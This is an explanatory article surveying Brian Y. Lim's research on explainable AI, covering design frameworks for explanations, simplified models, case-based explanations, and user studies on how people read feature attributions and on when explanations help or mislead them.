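# Brian Y. Lim on what explainable AI can offer users and human oversight

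## What does Lim think explanations are for, and why start from human reasoning?

Brian Y. Lim is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who studies how people make sense of decisions that software makes for them or about them. According to his faculty profile, NUS Computing's *Brian Lim Youliang*, he earned a degree in engineering physics at Cornell in 2006 and a doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon in 2012, and he leads the NUS Ubicomp Lab. He works on explainable AI (XAI), which covers methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. Older papers in human-computer interaction use the term "intelligibility" for a system's ability to explain what it did and why. Lim and his co-authors hold that designers should choose explanations based on how people reason, including how they reason badly, and then test them with the people who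 will use them.

### The basic terms

Suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant who earns $40,000 a year, owes $18,000 and missed two payments last year. The bank could give her a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the output for or against a prediction. Her debt might count 30 points against approval, the missed payments 15 against, and her income 20 in favour. Or the bank could give her a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the output would change if the input were different. For example, the model would have approved the loan if she had owed less than $12,000. Both explanations can be true, but as Ma (2024) points out in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an applicant who is turned down wants to know how to get approved. The scores don't tell her that. For a photograph or sound recording, the attribution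 is usually a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts that most influenced the prediction.

If the bank's model is a short decision tree, a loan officer can follow its branches to the refusal. This is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for people to read its actual reasoning. People can't read a large neural network this way, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which another method produces after training. Often that method trains a proxy model, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and serves as the explanation. The explanation may then lack faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the AI model actually computes. If the network relied on the applicant's postcode but the proxy points to her debts, she gets the wrong explanation, even though it is easy to follow.

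The other terms concern the person reading an explanation. Cognitive load is the mental effort it takes to read, remember and use the explanation. Forward simulation is a test of understanding in which a person predicts the AI's output, say for the applicant's brother, who earns less and owes nothing. Appropriate trust, or calibrated trust, is high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong. Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, correct or override the system. A loan officer who trusts every output equally will do little of this.

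### From smart devices to a research agenda

Lim came to explanations through context-aware computing, in which phones, offices and homes sense what people are doing and act on it without being asked. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards had argued in 2001 that such systems should tell users what they have sensed and what they are doing about it. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) credits this argument with starting much of the later work. Lim and Anind Dey turned it into a list of questions users might ask a system. Some are about its state: what are the inputs, what is the output, what else could the output have been, and how certain is the system? Others are about its reasoning: why, why not, what if, and how to.

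In 2009 Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared explanations of this kind in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, a controlled study with more than 200 participants. The participants saw examples of a system at work with automatically generated explanations, then took tests of how well they understood it. Those who were told why the system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Participants who were told why it had not acted otherwise understood it less well, though they performed adequately. Later summaries leave out this difference. For example, *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports both types as the most effective for understanding and trust.

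In further studies, people with the same goal and the same tool used different explanations. To work out how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, some used a What If explanation, while others acted the situation out and then asked Why. A ranking of explanation types can't account for that difference, which is a large part of why Lim's group turned to theory.

Before working on the theory, Lim surveyed the field with Abdul and three other co-authors. They started with 104 papers they knew to be relevant and 261 from a keyword search, cut these down to 289 core papers, and collected the 12,412 papers that cited them. They then mapped which core papers other researchers tended to cite together, and used topic modelling, a statistical method for grouping texts by vocabulary, to identify each cluster's topics.

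The map showed the new work on interpretable machine learning far from the older human-computer interaction research. Abdul and colleagues found that researchers on smart devices and intelligent interfaces strongly emphasized testing with real users, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly validated their methods on commonly available datasets. Cognitive psychology seemed to have had little influence on the machine-learning explanations, and few of them had reached an interactive application with real users. The machine-learning work had also become disconnected from earlier research on explaining expert systems. The human-computer interaction research had shortcomings too, since its studies of explanation had relied on simple, classical models and its interaction-design clusters were also far from psychological theory.

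Distance on such a map reflects citation habits, and Lim and his co-authors acknowledge that hand-picking the core papers may have biased it. The finding supports only the claim that the two communities were not reading each other's work much. It doesn't show whether the machine-learning explanations were bad for users, because the study didn't test them with users.

### The 2019 framework

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), with Lim as senior author, object to designers picking an explanation because a technique is popular or because it appears on a list of types. Their framework instead links explanation types to users' reasoning goals and biases. According to the NUS Ubicomp Lab's short handout for developers, *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, designers find out what users are trying to reason about and which biases are likely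 to mislead them, look up the matching explanation types, and combine them in one interface.

The framework begins with how people reason when things go well. People tend to want an explanation when something departs from what they expected. Following Tim Miller, who reviewed the social science of explanation for AI researchers, Wang and colleagues hold that explanations are mainly for learning. A person narrows an event's causes down to a few, then builds a general picture that lets her predict and control future events. She may reason from rules to a conclusion (deduction), from cases to a generalisation (induction), from an observation to its likeliest explanation (abduction), or from one case to a similar one (analogy). Medical schools teach the hypothetico-deductive method, a disciplined mixture of these in which students notice a problem, form a hypothesis, work out what else should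 be true if it holds, and look for findings that would refute it.

Miller also says that people who ask "why?" usually mean "why this and not that?". The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her when she expected approval. A counterfactual identifies the few factors that made the difference between refusal and approval, while an attribution lists influences and leaves her to guess which ones did.

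Lim and colleagues then match explanation types to users' goals. Someone looking for a cause can use the raw inputs (perhaps her income was mistyped), a Why explanation, or a Why Not explanation. Someone learning how the system generally behaves does better with its certainty and with examples, such as a typical approved applicant, one who was barely approved, and one who resembles her but got the opposite decision. For prediction and control, they recommend rules, counterfactuals and What If tests. They add that they know of no feature attribution that serves this goal, despite the popularity of attributions. That seems too strong for linear models, where anyone who has the weights can work out the next case by hand, but it is fair for the attributions people usually see, which are scores for a single prediction by an opaque model.

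The framework also covers errors in reasoning, using the distinction popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. System 1 works well for experienced doctors because they have seen many cases. Research on medical reasoning shows that experts tend to work from the findings to a diagnosis, while novices pick a diagnosis and look for findings that fit. Wang and colleagues take four biases from a review of decision-making in intensive care and pair each with something an AI system could display.

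| Bias | What goes wrong | What the system should show |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The case resembles a familiar condition, and the doctor doesn't check whether it resembles another one more | Typical patients for each diagnosis, how far the current patient is from them, and on which features |
| Availability | Memorable or unusual outcomes seem more common than they are | The base rate of each diagnosis in the training data |
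| Anchoring | The doctor fixes on an early idea and stops looking | Attributions for several diagnoses at once; counterfactual rules and What If tests of how easily the leading diagnosis would change |
| Confirmation | The doctor gathers evidence for the chosen diagnosis and neglects its rivals | Findings before diagnoses, plus base rates |

The anchoring remedy adapts the "premortem", an exercise in which people assume their decision has turned out wrong and try to explain how. Medical teachers already present such strategies as habits for doctors to acquire. Wang and colleagues want the display to support doctors who haven't acquired these habits or are too tired to use them. They don't claim to cover all such heuristics, of which psychologists have catalogued more than 50.

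Two of the remedies go against common practice. The first is for a doctor who has just seen a dramatic rare case, who needs to know how probable that diagnosis is before anyone looks at the patient. Designers who want to convey uncertainty normally show the model's confidence instead, which is the probability of a diagnosis given this patient's data. The second is to show findings before the machine's diagnosis, whereas interface designers usually put the answer first and leave the details for those who ask. Wang and colleagues choose this order because a doctor who has already seen the diagnosis is likely to look for support for it. They count attributions among the findings to show first, but an attribution is a score for or against some output and therefore reveals the diagnosis, so raw measurements would be safer.

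In this account, over-trust is a failure of slow thinking. A doctor can reason carefully and still go wrong because her tool is less accurate than she believes, as with a badly calibrated lab test. The advice is therefore to show users the system's inputs, its output and how certain it is. A user who notices an impossible blood-pressure reading, or a certainty of 55%, has grounds to discount that one prediction without rejecting the whole system. Lim and Dey had found in 2011 that showing low confidence can further reduce people's trust in a system that performs poorly, which is the desired effect. The argument depends on the confidence figure being accurate. The figure comes from the same model as the prediction, so an overconfident model would increase the trust that the display is meant to limit.

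### Trying it on clinicians

Wang and colleagues applied the framework by building a diagnosis aid for intensive care. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records, to predict a patient's conditions from the first 24 hours of vital signs. The model had 833 inputs, covering seven statistics for each of 17 vital signs in each of seven time windows, and most of the explanations grouped these back into the original 17. For one patient, the display suggested that the model had predicted shock because of low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure.

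Fourteen clinicians then took part in a co-design exercise, in which likely users work through a prototype alongside its designers. Each spent about half an hour on one or two real cases, thinking aloud. Most deliberately avoided the AI's diagnosis at the start because they wanted to form their own view first. They also avoided the attributions, which bears out the problem described above. Once they had a view, they used the AI to look for alternatives. The exception was a participant who saw the system get the first case right, began the second by looking at its predictions, and reached a faulty diagnosis.

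Other reactions led the designers to rethink their design. One doctor found it contradictory that systolic and diastolic blood pressure should have opposite effects on the predicted risk of a heart attack. Several wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, but had no use for a similarity score because they didn't trust its basis. They asked for base rates among similar patients, not across the whole dataset. They also wanted case notes and heart traces that the model had never used, because they would not diagnose from vital signs alone.

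An exercise like this is a good way to find out what people use and where a design confuses them. This one can't show that the explanations reduced bias or improved diagnosis, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure accuracy. The participants were 24 to 29 years old, all from one department, and had spent about two months on average in intensive care. The researchers sometimes prompted them to try particular features, and set aside the question of what happens when an explanation is wrong. They also interpreted the results using the framework they were testing. Wang and colleagues call the work a first step, which is about right, and note that the framework does not cover accountability or the detection of biased models.

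The paper by Wang and colleagues has still been influential. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) counts it among the works around which a research community formed. A corrigendum was published on September 16, 2019, but the publisher's notice on the paper's page doesn't describe the correction. The copy on the lab's site dates from January 2019, before the corrigendum.

Lim has put the view more bluntly in interviews. In NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022), he complained that many XAI techniques are hard to understand because they are "far too technical". He described AI systems as either silent partners that explain nothing or "geeks" that talk in jargon. He argued that we want colleagues who can explain their thinking in terms we can relate to, and should expect the same of AI. The clinicians' preferences complicate this appealing comparison, since most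 of them didn't want the AI's input until they had made up their own minds.

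## How does he make explanations easier to follow without making them false?

Suppose an AI model's price estimates rise steeply with floor area among small houses, level off among mid-sized ones, and rise steeply again among large ones. An explanation could give a single rate, such as $90,000 per thousand square feet, which is easy to read and remember but wrong for most houses. Drawing the full curve for every input would be accurate, but most readers would give up if there were ten or more charts. In NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020), Lim described the choice as between a bar chart that "lacks much detail" and line charts that are "overly tedious for people to read".

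The 2019 framework helps designers pick a type of explanation, but it doesn't cover how complicated to make it. In later work, Lim's group tried to measure how much effort an explanation takes to understand and to balance that against accuracy.

### Counting the bends in a curve

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, started from the generalized additive model (GAM), which gives every input its own curve and adds up the heights:

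price = constant + f₁(floor area) + f₂(age) + f₃(distance to work) + …

A generalized additive model (GAM) uses a curve to show how much each input contributes to the prediction. It is interpretable because readers can add up these contributions themselves. A sparse linear model is simpler. It drops the weaker inputs and gives each of the others a straight line, which takes only one number to describe. COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, combines the two and keeps curves only where they add the most accuracy.

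The measure of burden comes from research on graph reading, which finds that people take in a curve as a series of trends and slow down where a trend reverses. Abdul and colleagues therefore cut each curve at its peaks and troughs and count the pieces, which they call visual chunks. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and so three chunks. The cognitive load of a whole display is a weighted sum:

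load ∝ curved chunks + α × straight line graphs + β × bars

They set the weights by timing 305 online participants, who each studied one of 27 displays knowing that it would disappear before the questions began. According to the fitted coefficients, a straight line graph takes about as much effort to read as 1.8 curved chunks, and a bar about as much as 1.2. (The paper's figure of 0.686 for the bar is relative to a straight line graph.) Bars were quicker to read than straight line graphs, so COGAM moves every straight relationship into a single bar chart.

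The calibration is rougher than the formula makes it look, explaining about a third of the variation in (log) reading time. The number of bends also rose almost in step with the number of curves, which makes their effects hard to separate. With the number of curves held constant, extra chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The data are good evidence that more curves take longer to read, but not that more bends do. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) have since directly studied how such bends affect perceived load in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*.

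To simplify a GAM, the algorithm fits many versions of it. It removes the inputs that are least informative about the outcome and replaces the curves that are already closest to straight with lines. It fits the remaining curves with a penalty on bending as well as the usual penalty on error. A heavier bending penalty makes the curves smoother but less accurate. The designer then picks one of the resulting displays.

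Abdul and colleagues simulated this on four datasets, covering house prices in Boston and in Ames, the strength of concrete, and the quality of wine. On the Boston data and one other dataset, some COGAMs were as accurate as the full GAM with a load as low as the linear model's. Elsewhere, simplifying reduced accuracy, so how much a designer can simplify without losing accuracy depends on the data. In Ames, the linear model was already slightly more accurate than the GAM, so curves could add little.

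In the main user study, the researchers compared a Boston COGAM with the GAM and the linear model among 398 online participants. They had picked this COGAM to show the method at its best, with accuracy close to the GAM's and load close to the linear model's. (The paper reports 305 and 398 participants for the two user studies, but the three group sizes it lists for the main study add up to 381. NUS Computing gives 400 for both studies together.) Participants memorised a display, redrew it from memory, and matched shapes to the names of the inputs. They then got the display back and worked out how much the price would change if one input changed.

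They read COGAM as quickly as the linear model and redrew it as well, and did better on both counts than people given the full GAM. The three groups reported similar mental effort. On the what-if questions, however, the full GAM came out best, COGAM second and the linear model last. One participant complained that the bar-chart multipliers meant "doing a large portion of the math". (On how easy people found each display, the paper contradicts itself.)

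So the display that was hardest to memorise was the most useful to consult. Abdul and colleagues conclude that lower cognitive load gives people a more accurate picture of the model, but that holds for what people remembered, not for how well they answered with the chart in front of them. Simplifying makes most sense when users will have to act without seeing the explanation. The researchers do suggest matching the amount of detail to the task, with simple explanations for song recommendations and detailed ones for doctors.

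In this study, "accuracy" means how closely COGAM's predictions match real house prices. COGAM makes the predictions itself, so there was no separate opaque model to misdescribe.

### A rule and its exceptions

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) explains an opaque model, a random forest (many decision trees combined) that predicts house prices from four attributes. It uses a proxy made of simple rates and borrows from the way physics students learn Newton's laws before relativity. Users first learn a rule for typical cases, then a short list of changes for unusual ones. In one version, houses under 2,500 square feet gain $95,000 for each thousand square feet. For larger houses, users add $120,000 to that rate, making it $215,000.

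The method finds the dividing line and both sets of rates from the AI's predictions. To keep the exceptions few, training minimises

(proxy's estimate − AI's prediction)² + λ × (total size of the exceptions)

so that changes which improve the match only a little shrink towards zero.

For house prices, a single rule for all houses differed from the AI's prediction by $68,400 on average. The rule with exceptions differed by $53,800, and two separate rules by $48,500. Popular attribution methods use a new rule for each house, which reduced the difference to $32,400. But the rates then change from one house to the next, so people can't learn a rule that stays the same.

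After trying the designs on 14 students, Bo and colleagues ran a study with 160 online participants, each of whom saw one kind of explanation across 30 houses. Participants predicted the AI's price for each house before seeing the explanation. The average house cost about $590,000. People who learned the single rule were off by $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for everyone else. Those who learned the single rule or the rule with exceptions took about 47 seconds per prediction, and the others took 56. The rule with exceptions therefore helped people understand the AI as well as two separate rules did, and let them make predictions as quickly as the single rule did.

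The design was meant to aid memory, but the evidence that it does is weaker. When participants had to recall the rates, the groups differed notably only on the constant term. Even there, the rule with exceptions had no significant advantage over two separate rules.

### Working from a house with a known price

Users have to apply the abstract numbers in both charts and rates to the case in front of them. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concrete case instead, as property valuers do. A valuer finds a similar house that has sold, called a comparable, and adjusts its price for the differences.

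Say the comparable sold for $500,000. The house in question has 1,500 more square feet but is two grades lower in build quality. At $70,000 per thousand square feet and $30,000 per grade, the estimate is:

$500,000 + (1.5 × $70,000) − (2 × $30,000) = $500,000 + $105,000 − $60,000 = $545,000

The net adjustment is $45,000. (The paper uses the same differences and rates but prints $65,000, and its second introductory example has the wrong sign.)

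Fixed rates go wrong when the two houses are very different, because the value of an extra thousand square feet varies from one house to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the price in steps. Each step is a hypothetical house a little more like the target, with a price that follows the AI model's predictions. In one example from their interface, a comparable sold for $600,000. Reducing its floor area to match the target's takes off $76,800. Improving its condition by one point adds $2,800, and moving it 0.05 miles closer to downtown adds $44,800, which brings the price to about $570,700. A valuer might object to adding $44,800 for roughly 80 metres, and she can see that adjustment because it has its own step.

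The example also shows that the path is an approximation. Its steps add up to a fall of about $29,300, whereas the AI's predictions for the two houses differ by $49,800. After averaging in a second comparable, the method estimates the target's price at $620,200, while the AI predicts $504,600. Much of that gap arises because the method starts from the comparables' real sale prices, both of which the AI had underestimated. The final figure therefore partly corrects the AI's output as well as explaining it.

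Many paths lead from one house to another. Zhang and colleagues train theirs to satisfy five desiderata, each with an adjustable weight:

- Faithfulness: the price at each step matches what the AI would predict for that hypothetical house.
- Sparsity: few attributes change at each step.
- Disjointness: each attribute changes only once along the path.
- Monotonicity: attributes and price don't reverse direction.
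- Evenness: the steps change the price by similar amounts.

Putting more weight on sparsity, disjointness, monotonicity or evenness made the path less faithful, so the researchers chose settings that improved readability without a sharp drop in faithfulness. Extra weight on monotonicity reduced faithfulness but barely changed the number of reversals. In simulations on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug response and crop yields, the stepwise paths still tracked the AI more closely than fixed-rate adjustments, a regression on the comparables, or the comparables alone.

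In the largest user study, 330 online participants estimated house prices or salaries with one of these four aids and gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. People who used the stepwise paths made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges. Because a narrow range can miss the true value, the study also used a combined measure that rewards both closeness and precision, and people using the paths did better on that too. Errors were lowest with two or three comparables and rose again with four. Participants did not rate the paths as significantly more helpful or easier to use.

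Participants estimated real prices and salaries, not the AI's output. The study is therefore good evidence that the paths help people make estimates, but only indirect evidence that they help people understand the AI.

An earlier study with 25 students gives some idea of how people use the paths. Several found the full table overwhelming and kept it closed. One checked it in the first few cases, was convinced, and then felt too lazy to open it. Five property professionals liked changing one attribute at a time, which matched their own practice. But one of them warned that hypothetical houses have no market price and that building each step on the last could add uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee that a path is faithful.

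### Explaining sounds

Unlike a house, a voice recording has no named attributes, and the usual explanation is a saliency map over a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies that few people can read. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) built a network called RexNet that recognises emotion in speech and explains its answer in terms closer to what listeners notice. They trained it on recordings of 24 actors speaking fixed sentences in eight emotions.

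The design follows a psychological account in which people select part of what they sense, organise it into cues, and interpret the cues by comparing them with examples they remember. RexNet has a counterpart for each stage:

1. It highlights the moments that mattered for the predicted emotion and discounts those that would also matter for a rival. For anger against happiness, the score at each moment is (importance for anger) × (1 − importance for happiness).
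2. It measures six vocal cues, which are shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses.
3. It compares the recording with a version of the same voice saying the same words in another emotion, and reports each cue as higher, lower or similar. Angry speech, for instance, is typically shriller and louder than happy speech, at a similar pitch.

RexNet's initial guess at the emotion, made before it compares any cues, was right 79.5% of the time, against 75.7% for a basic network without the explanation modules. (An article from NUS Computing calls the basic network state-of-the-art, which overstates it.) RexNet's final answer, after the comparison, was right 78.5% of the time. Lim told NUS Computing that a system which reasons in a more human way is more interpretable and "actually performs better", but the improvement seems to come from training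 the network on several related tasks at once, since the human-like comparison itself lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

The third stage also fell short of the plan, which was for RexNet to generate the alternative voice. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips, where guessing would give 12.5%. For the user studies, Zhang and Lim instead used real recordings of the same actor, and they included only cases in which the AI was right and its explanations were coherent. The studies therefore test whether explanations of this kind can help, but leave open whether RexNet's own output does.

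After a think-aloud study with 14 people, the researchers recruited 175 online participants and excluded 14 who never played a clip. Participants named the emotion in each recording with either no explanation, a saliency bar, alternative recordings, alternative recordings plus cues, or the bar, recordings and cues together. Participants didn't see the AI's answer, because people in a pilot had copied it.

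Only the recordings combined with cues clearly raised people's confidence in the correct emotion compared with no explanation. The recordings alone had a marginal effect and the saliency bar had none. Adding the saliency bar to the recordings and cues removed their benefit, even though people rated the full set as helpful. Some of the gain may have little to do with explaining AI. One participant described playing the labelled recordings and choosing the closest match, and labelled examples would help with this task even without AI.

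In *Diagrammatization*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to heart murmurs, which doctors already explain with a standard drawing of how loud the abnormal sound is between the heart's normal "lub" and "dub". A murmur that swells and fades makes a diamond, which suggests a stiffened aortic valve, while a steady one makes a flat band, which suggests a leaking mitral valve. Their network, DiagramNet, locates the murmur, fits each candidate disease's characteristic shape to the murmur's loudness, and uses how well each shape fits to help make a diagnosis. The doctor sees the best-fitting shape drawn over the sound.

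Fitting the diagram is part of DiagramNet's prediction, so the diagram isn't a post-hoc explanation. On 1,000 recordings divided equally among normal hearts and four valve diseases, DiagramNet reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for a basic network. In a qualitative study, medical students preferred the diagrams to saliency maps. However, a murmur with a cause other than these four diseases would still get one of the five labels, possibly with a convincing diagram.

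### One recipe, tried mostly on house prices

All five projects begin with something people already do, such as following a trend in a graph, learning a rule before its exceptions, or comparing one case with another. Lim and his co-authors then express it in a form that a computer can count or fit, run simulations, and test the result on users. In COGAM, Incremental XAI and Comparables XAI, this lets designers choose how much accuracy to give up for readability. With RexNet and DiagramNet, the researchers tried to avoid this trade-off by building the familiar form of reasoning into the model.

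The quantitative results for these methods come mostly from online participants and small problems. Three of the five projects used house prices, with 12 inputs in COGAM's main study, six in Comparables XAI and four in Incremental XAI. The lay participants were also a select group, since only about one in five of those who attempted COGAM's main study passed its graph-reading test, and about one in three passed the screening for Incremental XAI. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users lack the skills to interpret such explanations effectively.

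The people tested also don't always match the intended users. Bo and colleagues designed their method for novices and don't expect it to help experts much, so online participants are a reasonable choice. Zhang and colleagues say they are not proposing Comparables XAI for lay people's everyday tasks, but its measured gains come from 330 online participants. Their evidence from professionals comes from five interviews.

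## Where do explanations fail, by his own evidence?

Lim's group had spent years designing explanations around human reasoning, but Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) acknowledged in *CoAX* that XAI's goal of improving people's understanding and decisions "remains elusive". They cite one study in which explanations of single predictions made people's decisions worse, and another in which a popular kind of feature attribution reduced people's understanding of a model. They complain that researchers have mostly guessed at the causes of such results.

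### Readable models and missed mistakes

The most surprising result they cite comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices, most with help from a linear model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave each input. The model used either two or eight inputs, but the predictions were identical, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the display.

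People who could see the two-input model's weights were the best at forward simulation but no better at using the model. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than anyone else, although following them would have improved their estimates. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the weights corrected those prices less than people who couldn't.

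The likely cause was too much information. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd apartments essentially removed the gap. These results give the explanation some support, and it fits the concern with cognitive load behind COGAM.

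The participants in *CoAX* saw an interpretable model, not a post-hoc explanation, although the paper describes the result as a finding about explanations. They missed the mistakes even though the weights on screen were exactly what the model computed.

### How people read the scores

To find out how people go wrong, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI's outputs, such as whether it would label a wine Type 1 or Type 2 from five chemical measurements. Sometimes the students had a feature attribution, with bars pointing towards one type or the other. Sometimes they had importance scores, which keep only the scores that supported the AI's output and don't show which output that was. The researchers identified four strategies:

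- Fixed attributes: pick a few measurements that seem to matter in general, recall past wines with similar values, and ignore the explanation.
- Highlighted attributes: find the measurements with the highest scores for this wine, then recall past wines with similar values on those.
- Adding up: work out which type each score favours and see which side has the larger total.
- Score patterns: look only at the scores and ignore the measurements, as in "if vinegar taint outranks alcohol, it's Type 1".

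Suppose a strong wine's alcohol counts 5 points towards Type 2, its sulphates 1 point towards Type 2, and its vinegar taint 2 points towards Type 1. The total is 4 points in favour of Type 2, which is what the AI predicts. Adding the scores works because attribution methods divide the model's output among the inputs, so the scores roughly sum to that output. It also works for a weak wine with the same scores in the opposite directions, where the total favours Type 1 by 4 points. But the importance scores for the two wines are identical, with 5 for alcohol, 1 for sulphates and 0 for vinegar taint. Someone who has learned that high alcohol scores go with Type 2 will misclassify the weak wine.

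CoAX turns each strategy into a small program that imitates a person using it. The program stores past cases and gives each one a weight:

weight = e^(−α × difference from the new case) × (time since it was seen)^(−0.5)

A higher α makes dissimilar cases count for less. A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago, and the program drops the oldest cases. The probability of answering Type 2 is past Type 2 wines' share of the total weight. Depending on the strategy, the difference between cases is the gap in a few fixed measurements, in the highlighted ones, or in the scores themselves. For the adding-up strategy, the program converts the total score into a probability. If the display doesn't show each score's direction, the program estimates it from past cases.

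The researchers then ran a larger forward-simulation study with 335 online participants. They had excluded another 165 people who failed simple questions about the display, such as which two attributes had the highest scores. Those 165 were a third of everyone who tried, and a bank or hospital couldn't exclude such users.

Participants practised on 10 cases with feedback. They then predicted the AI's output for 18 cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it, and did the whole sequence twice. Each person worked with one of three datasets, on income, forest cover or wine. A participant who guessed would be right about half the time.

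| What participants had | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions on screen | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores on screen | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attributions during practice only | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores during practice only | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanation at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

People scored very well while they could see attributions, but the bars nearly reveal the AI's output, so a high score mainly shows that people can add up bars. On the forest data, participants whose attributions were removed did no better than those who had never had any. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend of lasting learning from explanations, but it was statistically significant in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data.

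When importance scores were on screen, the fixed-attributes strategy, which ignores the explanation, best fitted 22–35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. The adding-up strategy best fitted another 37–39%, and the score-patterns strategy only 3–7%. One of the 20 students reported using the scores a lot at first, then losing faith in them because they sometimes led to wrong answers.

Random choice was the best fit for 14.2% of participants. Some of them may not have been trying, but anyone using a strategy that CoAX doesn't include could look random too.

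All these shares depend on how well CoAX describes people. The researchers compared it with three standard machine-learning methods trained to stand in for each participant. CoAX assigned the highest likelihood to people's actual answers in every condition. A model with more adjustable settings can do this more easily, so the paper also reports the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra settings. Lower scores are better. CoAX's BIC is narrowly the best when people are given importance scores (25.8, against 27.0 for the next best) or no explanation (26.0 against 26.7). For attributions it scores 25.7, worse than a nearest-neighbour method (22.3) and a small neural network (21.3), although the paper marks CoAX's figure as the best.

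The average accuracy of CoAX's simulated participants has a correlation of 0.988 with that of real participants. But the simulated participants use settings fitted to those same people, so the correlation doesn't show that CoAX can predict how new users will behave.

The researchers then used simulated participants for experiments that would be costly with people, such as varying the number of attributes. They present the results as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions need real user studies. They warn developers not to invent the strategies themselves, since developers may not think like users. The model's four strategies come only from university students, and the researchers say it underrepresents marginalised groups. CoAX covers only forward simulation, and a designer who optimised explanations for that alone could neglect trust, satisfaction and better decisions. Bin Rawshan and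 colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Uncertain inputs

In the CoAX studies every measurement was exact. Real instruments have errors, and an attribution for "12% alcohol" can mislead if the true figure might be 11% or 13%. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, compared two responses. One shows the uncertainty by adding a plus-or-minus figure to each score. The other suppresses it by shifting the scores away from unreliable inputs. To do this, the method fits a simple proxy model that minimises

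mismatch with the AI's outputs + λ × sum of (input's uncertainty × its weight)²

so an uncertain input gets a smaller weight and the others make up for it. In one example, alcohol's score falls from +2.5 to +1.3 and the score for sulphur dioxide rises from 0.9 to 1.4.

Suppression doesn't change the AI model, which may rely on the alcohol input as much as before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead people to think an input hardly matters when it does. They recommend showing the ordinary scores first and the suppressed ones as a supplement. They also built a version that retrains the AI to rely less on uncertain inputs, which avoids the discrepancy between the scores and the model, but they didn't test it with users.

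In interviews with 12 people, some felt that seeing the uncertainty helped them understand the system better, while others found it too much information. One interviewee believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its quality score, but the display showed its effect as −0.1, plus or minus 1.0. She used the margin to justify raising her estimate by a full point.

In a larger study, the researchers analysed 131 online participants who accepted or rejected borderline wines. Showing the uncertainty lengthened each decision from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds without improving decisions or raising trust. Suppressing it seemed to help people decide correctly, with about 13.9 correct decisions out of 15 compared with 12.6 for ordinary attributions, though the paper's summary table lists this difference as not significant. Trust ratings also rose from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 means people "slightly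 agree" that they trust the system and 2 means they "agree".

But the system had classified every wine in the study correctly, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 15 out of 15, although participants had been warned that it could be wrong. The results therefore don't show whether participants trusted the system only when they should have, and Wang and colleagues expect suppressed explanations to produce inappropriate trust when the prediction is wrong. People who saw suppressed explanations also gave narrower margins of error for their own estimates, even though the measurements were no more precise.

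### Degraded images

Images have a similar problem, since cameras move, lose focus or record the wrong colours. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, found that saliency maps shift as image quality falls, even when the prediction stays right. In one case the network correctly labels a blurred photo "fish", but the map highlights the man in the picture, so a user checking the map would probably reject the correct label.

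Retraining on blurred images is the usual remedy. It can improve the predictions, but the maps often stay wrong because nothing in the training corrects them. Zhang and colleagues add that correction in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images and save its saliency maps.
2. Blur the images or change their colours or lighting.
3. Train a second network on the degraded images to predict the label, reproduce the map from the clean image, and estimate how degraded the image is.

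For blurred wearable-camera photos, the usual retraining improved the maps' match with the clean-image maps by less than 44%, while the new method improved it by up to 229%. The new network's predictions also improved. All the maps remained poor for image captioning, a harder task.

In one study, 32 online participants marked the parts of a clear photo that mattered for its label, then rated maps made for the same photo at different levels of blur. They gave the clean-image maps 7.8 out of 10 on blurred photos, the corrected maps between 6.0 and 7.2, and the uncorrected maps between 3.1 and 5.0. Zhang and colleagues also report that corrected maps improved people's performance and seemed more helpful.

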